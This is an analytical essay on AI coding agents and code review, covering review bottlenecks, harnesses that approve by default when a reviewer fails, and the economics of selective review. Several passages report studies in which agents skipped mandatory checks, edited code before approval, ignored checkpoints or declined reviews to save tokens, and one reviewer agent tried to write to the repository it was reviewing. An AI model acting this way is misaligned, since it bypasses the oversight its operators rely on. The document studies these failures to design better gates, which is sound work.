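The delay from slow reviews can't by itself explain why firms didn't finish more features. If every pull request takes three and a half days longer, features arrive three and a half days later, and after that they should arrive as often as before. A lasting effect on output requires something else. For example, reviewing may take time that developers would otherwise spend on new features, or each feature may now involve more pull requests. The backlog could also keep growing. The published summaries of the study don't show which of these happened.

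By March 2026, 80% of the firms used some AI tool for review, yet UA.News reports that AI agents wrote only 23.3% of the review comments. So the finding is mainly about human review with some AI help. It doesn't show what would happen in a firm where an AI reviewer could approve changes alone.

The delay may also be specific to agents. When Jellyfish described an earlier version of the study, which covered 500 companies, it also reported no significant increase in features shipped, but it wrote that pull requests in its own data were moving through the process faster. The most likely reason for the difference is that more firms had moved from assistants to agents by the later version, although the larger sample could also have changed the result.

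*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar loss between writing code and releasing it in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. IT Brew reports that agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. MIT Sloan notes that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly.

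The researchers conclude that human work at the later stages limits the gains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more AI effort would be useless without more human effort, so 0.25 means that AI can't easily replace human work. A blog post about the study, also called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), restates the argument with Amdahl's law, which gives a program's overall speedup when only part of it runs faster. If developers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI makes that part five times faster, they finish only 1/(0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1.47 times as much. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they would finish at most 1.67 times as much.

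This reasoning shows that something other than writing code takes time, but not that review does. The drop from 741% to 65% happens before any reviewer sees the code, and may largely mean that agents write longer code for the same change.

### Is review really the bottleneck?

Developers mostly believe that review is the bottleneck. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 people, described by IT Brew, 85% said the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and validating it. Nearly half of those in the LeadDev survey named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck. However, people are more likely to notice delays that affect them directly, and the GitLab report also points to compliance, security scanning and deployment.

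Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, argues that review is the bottleneck for only a few teams. It suggests counting the changes that have passed review but haven't reached users. If approved changes pile up, the slow step must come after review, and faster reviews would only add to the pile. It states, without giving a source, that 92% of teams deploy in batches and 8% deploy each change independently, so by this test at most 8% are held up by review.

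The test is a sensible place to start because work does collect in front of the slowest step, but approved changes can pile up even when deployment isn't the slowest step. If a team releases everything it has approved each Friday, changes collect during the week. If the team reviewed twice as many changes, twice as many could go out on Friday, so review could still be what limits its output. The weekly release adds delay but doesn't reduce throughput. Deployment is the constraint only if some approved changes are left over after each release, or if releases can't get any larger without becoming too risky or too slow to test.

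Other critics, including an O'Reilly article, place the constraint in product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance and release processes. The article cites data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests. Activity on developers' separate branches was very high, while throughput on the main branch was flat or falling. This is consistent with the idea that writing code was never the problem, but it isn't evidence that deployment is. Changes reach the main branch before they are deployed, so something earlier held these back, possibly review or failing tests.

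In the same article, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, named verification, code review and security as her team's new bottlenecks. She also singled out the systems that build and test each change. Her team makes a coding agent and uses it heavily, so it may have hit these bottlenecks sooner than most.

People disagree partly because they start measuring at different points. A company's process runs from deciding what to build to getting it to customers, and review may be a small part of that. A system of coding agents starts with a task and ends with a merge, so review is one of the few steps that can delay it. Both sides could be right about different systems. A team could find out whether review limits its own throughput by adding reviewers for a few weeks and checking whether more finished work reaches users, not just whether more code is approved.

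Where people still review every change, the speed of an AI gate that runs first matters very little. A fifteen-minute gate would add about 0.1% to the 10.48 days the average pull request took in Chen and Stratton's data. But the gate can affect throughput by changing the quality of what reaches the human reviewers. Suppose they can do 100 reviews a day and send back 30% of the changes, so they approve 70. If the gate fixed enough errors to cut that share to 20%, they would approve 80 without working any faster. If it passed on longer changes and a list of doubtful findings, each review would take longer and they would approve fewer.

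## Should every change have to pass the gate?

A team could shorten the review queue by letting some changes skip the gate. If the worker chooses which ones, it may exempt too many, because agents often skip checks that their instructions require.

*VISTA* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents build web applications from visual designs. The prompt included an instruction to compare each finished page with its design, but the logs of 73% of runs contain no such comparison. The agents did follow instructions about which software to build with. *AgentLens* (2026) summarizes 32 reviews of coding agents' runs. At least 15 reported that the agent had skipped or merged steps, edited code before it had approval, or failed to stop at a mandatory checkpoint.

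Many projects keep standing instructions for agents in a file that the harness loads at the start of each session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared such files with 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others practically never. The scripts used for the comparison examined committed files, so they couldn't detect whether an agent had asked for a review. Still, the results suggest that agents that follow a team's naming rules might not follow the other instructions in the file.

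A tutorial on the programming education site freeCodeCamp describes the same problem with review itself. The Superpowers toolkit prompts an agent to have other agents review its work, but according to the tutorial, the agent often decides against it to save tokens. The tutorial gives no figures and promotes an alternative, Claude Forge, in which an orchestrator won't continue until the reviewer has returned a signal. However, the orchestrator is itself a Claude Code session following written instructions, so a model is still enforcing the rule, though it has less reason than the worker to skip a review.

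### Gates that approve by default

An ordinary program can enforce the gate and still let unreviewed code through. For example, the reviewer in Honegumi RAG Assistant, a tool that writes scripts for planning experiments, can send a script back twice (*Source code for honegumi_rag_assistant.nodes.reviewer*). The program then approves the third version without another review, so that the two agents can't go on forever. It also approves the script if the call to the reviewer fails. Without an OpenAI API key, it only searches for placeholders such as "TODO" before approving.

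In all three cases, the next step receives the script in the same field that holds reviewer-approved scripts. A separate note explains what happened if the reviewer crashed or the limit was reached, but there is no note if the key is missing.

Approving by default may be reasonable for a tool whose user will read the script anyway, but it is riskier when approval leads straight to a merge. Claude Forge instead allows three rounds of disagreement, after which a human has to decide, and it undoes that phase of the work if the final reviewer objects.

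If a reviewer crashed at random on 5% of changes and the harness approved them all, a catch rate of 60% would fall only to 57%. But crashes are probably not random, because very large changes are more likely to exceed a time limit or the amount of text a model can read, and they are more likely to contain errors. An expired key is worse, because the catch rate drops to zero while the approval rate rises, which could look like an improvement in the code.

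### When does a review count as complete?

*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) studies this kind of failure using OpenTerminalAgent, a program that runs coding agents from several companies. After one agent answers a request, an agent from another company reviews the answer. The review is advisory and arrives after the answer has been delivered.

Xu and Chen simulated faults to see how the program recorded them. They found three ways for a failed review to count as a success:

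| Fault | What the program originally recorded |
|---|---|
| The reviewer received only part of its input but returned a clean verdict | Completed review |
| Something cancelled the review while the reviewer's process was shutting down | Completed review |
| The reviewer exited with an error code after printing a well-formed verdict | Completed review |

In the partial-input test, the program accepted a clean verdict even when the reviewer had received only 1% of the 300,000-character text. These simulations show that the failures were possible in this program, but they don't measure how often the failures happened in use.

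Xu and Chen repaired all three, but they found the third only after they had started collecting data for their next experiment. The program hadn't saved the exit codes, so they couldn't tell whether the fault had affected any of the 27 records collected so far. They excluded all 27 from the analysis and started again. A harness should therefore count an approval only if the reviewer received the whole change, finished normally and returned a usable verdict, and it should save evidence of each.

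To check whether a reviewer could alter the code it was reviewing, they also asked reviewers to write to a test repository. Claude had no tools for writing, and Codex tried in all five of its trials but failed each time. The restriction worked in all ten trials, but that is too few to show that it always would.

### Learning which reviews to skip

In a pilot, Xu and Chen collected 20 pairs of answers and reviews. Eight of the reviews (40%) contained a material finding, meaning one that would substantially improve the answer's correctness, safety or another important quality. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 19% to 64%.

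Even the eight material findings are hard to interpret. An agent wrote the tasks, which asked for analysis of a codebase rather than changes to it, and one Claude model judged each finding once. Codex made a material finding in six of its ten reviews of Claude, and Claude did so in two of its ten reviews of Codex, but the two sets of reviews covered different tasks. The pilot shows that an AI reviewer from another company can find something important, but not how much its reviews would improve the finished code.

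A review can also take longer than the work itself or add little time to it. Claude needed a median of 118 seconds to review answers that Codex had produced in 78, while Codex needed 25 seconds to review answers that had taken Claude 283.

Twelve of the 20 reviews found nothing material. Skipping those would have saved money, but nobody knew beforehand which ones they would be. Xu and Chen designed a trial to test whether a cheap model can predict which reviews will find nothing. Small language models receive only basic information about the task, such as its type, its length and whether errors occurred, and recommend whether to skip the review. Every answer is reviewed regardless of the recommendation, so the researchers can then count how many material findings would have been missed by following it.

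This protects users during the trial and provides the missing comparison. It also allows the small model to be compared with random skipping. If 160 of 400 reviews contained a material finding, skipping 80 at random would miss 32 of them on average, so the model is useful only if it misses clearly fewer when it skips the same number.

The trial ends at 80 recommended skips or 400 answers, whichever comes first. Even if none of the 80 skipped reviews contained anything material, the true rate of material findings among such reviews could still be as high as about 4.5%. The trial has no results yet. By 7 October 2026, Xu and Chen had recorded eight answers since restarting it. Xu develops OpenTerminalAgent and may benefit if people adopt it.

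There is some evidence that checking only selected steps within a task works. In the preliminary study of *SWE-VERIFIER*, checking only the closing steps of each task, 4% of all steps, worked as well as checking every step. Checking at regular intervals didn't help as much. A later version uses a small model to score each proposed action and asks for alternatives only when the score is low. With this version, the agent solved 77.2% of tasks at 1.09 times the baseline cost, compared with 75.5% without checks. When the agent's own model checked every step, the agent solved 75.3% at 3.35 times the baseline cost.

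The differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation between runs, and the cost figures leave out the cost of running the small model. But neither problem is large enough to explain the saving over checking every step. Closing steps were also a good place to check, which matters here because a review gate sits at the same point.

### How errors build up over twenty requests

BOBA-Bench provides the strongest argument for checking every change. Its ten models worked through chains of 20 requests, and without any outside check they passed every hidden test at the end of 51% of the chains on average. The rates ranged from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5.

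Most individual requests went well. As long as a chain had no errors so far, the models failed only about 3 to 6% of requests, depending on the model. But if each request fails with probability h, the chance of completing 20 in a row without a failure is (1 − h)²⁰:

| Failure rate per request | Chains with no failure in 20 requests |
|---|---|
| 3% | 54% |
| 4% | 44% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 6% | 29% |

In their first attempts, the models completed 28 to 56% of chains without a failure, and the formula overestimated each model's share by less than three percentage points. The failure rate in chains that were still free of errors didn't rise much over the 20 requests, so most of the decline comes from having more opportunities to fail.

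Some chains recovered from failures, so an average of 51% ended with correct code although only 39% had no failure along the way. But only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, depending on the model, and those repairs came within one or two requests.

The damage that an uncorrected error does to the next request gets worse as errors add up. Cuadron and Gupta counted how often five models failed each later request's own tests:

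| Uncorrected errors in the code | Requests that failed, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| None | 8–12% |
| One | 13–22% |
| Two | 28–39% |
| Three | 34–49% |
| Five or more | 67–93% |

This table exaggerates the effect because errors accumulate in chains that are difficult anyway, but the earlier comparison with the developers' correct code suggests that much of the effect is real. The models also failed more often when they started from broken code, even when the next request didn't touch the code that had failed. The difference in those cases was 14 to 26 points, although the estimates are very uncertain. It may therefore be hard to tell in advance which errors are safe to leave.

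Different models also tend to fail on the same requests. When two models both failed somewhere in the same chain, their first failure was on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if the positions were unrelated. This is encouraging for selective review because it means some requests are predictably risky, but the reviewer may have trouble with those requests too.

This supports checking every change, but not necessarily with another model, and the quality of the check can matter more than whether every change receives one. Suppose a worker fails 5% of requests and repairs 45% of the errors it learns about. A perfect check after every request would raise the share of chains with no remaining errors from 36% to 57%. A reviewer that caught 23% of errors, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in BOBA-Bench, would raise it only to about 39%, assuming that it also rejected 8% of correct code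 and the worker broke 1.5% of that rejected code.

### When can a system tolerate errors?

Cursor's experience seems to be evidence against making every change pass the gate. Lin suggests that an efficient system may have to accept a small, steady rate of errors and clean them up before release.

The two accounts differ partly because other agents could notice errors more easily in the browser project. Lin's examples are typos and changed interfaces. The browser consisted of Rust packages, and the Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes, so the next agent to build the project would see them. BOBA-Bench uses Python, which has no comparable compilation step, and counts errors that the agents' own tests had missed.

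Suppose, for example, that agents commit 1,000 changes an hour and 5% contain an error. If 40 of those 50 errors break the build and agents fix each one within 15 minutes, about ten will be open at any time, however long the project runs. The other ten errors an hour don't break anything visible. If nobody looks for them, there will be 1,680 after a week. Somebody who counted only broken builds would still report a small and steady error rate.

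Cursor's agents were slow to notice some problems. According to Lin, they sometimes wrote code that leaked memory or got stuck, which a person would have spotted but agents didn't always notice. The team had to add tools to control these processes. An early version of the browser also settled on a design that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. A clean-up just before release would be a poor time to discover such a mistake.

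Cursor's tasks may also have depended on each other less than BOBA-Bench's. In BOBA-Bench, 73% of requests after the first used something an earlier request had introduced, and nearly all changed a file that an earlier one had changed. Cursor's workers had separate tasks. Each also sent its planner a note at the end with any concerns and departures from the plan, so a worker could tell another agent about a problem, while agents in BOBA-Bench had only the repository. But Lin doesn't measure how much Cursor's tasks overlapped, and some workers did change the same files.

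The two projects also define success differently. In BOBA-Bench, one failing test fails the whole chain. At the last request, the models passed its tests in 84 to 94% of chains, but 29 to 55% of chains still had a failing test from earlier work. Many of those projects would probably be acceptable as prototypes. Cursor never intended its browser for outside use and expected the code to have imperfections, a standard that a bank couldn't apply to its payment system.

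BOBA-Bench provides much stronger evidence because it used hidden tests to count failures in eight attempts at every chain. Lin's account gives no error figures, so it is weak evidence that the errors Cursor's agents left behind were harmless.

### A rule for selective review

A team can decide which changes to review by comparing a review's expected savings with its cost. In the notation of the earlier formula, a review turns a wrong change into a correct one with probability edr. If an error that escapes costs L more than one fixed at the gate, a review saves edrL on average.

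The review itself costs c and the delay costs w. The reviewer also wrongly rejects the change with probability (1 − e)f. Each false rejection costs a needless revision, k, and has a probability b of breaking correct code, which again costs L. Review is therefore worthwhile when

edrL > c + w + (1 − e)f(k + bL).

The following numbers are illustrative:

| | Typo fix in documentation | Database migration |
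|---|---|---|
| Chance that the change is wrong (e) | 0.5% | 10% |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | 40% |
| Repair rate (r) | 50% | 50% |
| Extra cost of an escaped error (L) | $20 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the review (c) | $1 | $5 |
| Cost of the delay (w) | $0.50 | $10 |
| False-rejection rate (f) | 5% | 30% |
| Cost of a needless revision (k) | $1 | $10 |
| Chance that it breaks correct code (b) | 2% | 2% |
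| Expected saving | $0.03 | $400 |
| Expected cost | $1.57 | $126 |

A database migration changes how a program stores its data, so an error can destroy records that are hard to recover. With these numbers, reviewing it is clearly worthwhile, even though the reviewer misses most errors. With the catch and false-rejection rates of Claude Opus 5.5 in BOBA-Bench, the expected saving would be $230 and the cost about $44. Most of the $126 cost in the table comes from the small chance that a needless revision breaks a correct migration. The team could reduce that cost by having a person confirm the reviewer's objection before the worker changes anything.

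Reviewing the typo fix would pay for itself only if an escaped error cost at least about $3,100. If such fixes were wrong half as often, no value of L would justify review, because needless revisions would break more fixes than the reviewer would correct. This is the condition from the earlier section under which a gate does harm.

The tutorial on freeCodeCamp divides changes in a similar way, based on experience. It recommends review loops for logins, payments, migrations, infrastructure and unfamiliar codebases, and a single pass for prototypes, small scripts and small changes to familiar code. The author estimates that the loops can triple token use and turn a 10-minute task into one of 30 to 45 minutes. But size is an unreliable guide to risk, since the change that would have broken logins at Anthropic was one line long. The harness should therefore select changes for review based on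 facts such as which files they touch, rather than their length or the worker's description of them as typo fixes.

The cost of an escaped error also depends on how many later tasks build on the change. If an error makes each of five later tasks 15 percentage points more likely to fail, and a failed task costs $100, L rises by $75. A small change to shared code may be worth reviewing for this reason alone. Cuadron and Gupta likewise advise people to check a request before they build on it, because a later check comes after the mistake has spread.

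Each review delays other changes more when the gate is busy. In the earlier example of a single reviewer, exempting three of the 19 changes that arrive each hour would cut the average time at the gate from an hour to 15 minutes. Even if the reviewer charges very little, those three reviews have a serious drawback because they hold up the migrations behind them. The threshold for review should therefore be higher when the gate is busy than when it is idle.

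The same rule usually favours running good automated tests on every change. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that one run of their hidden tests costs about a tenth of a cent in computing time and typically takes 16 to 17 seconds. Their estimate leaves out the cost of writing and maintaining the tests, which can be considerable. Once a team has the tests, though, it gains little by skipping them, even for a typo fix.

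e is the hardest number to obtain, because a team that exempts a kind of change stops learning how often those changes are wrong. A harness could still send a random 5% of exempted changes to review. The reviewer may miss most of the errors, so the team would also need to trace later bug fixes back to the changes that caused them. If exempted changes start to cause fixes that take a lot of work, the exemption is too broad.
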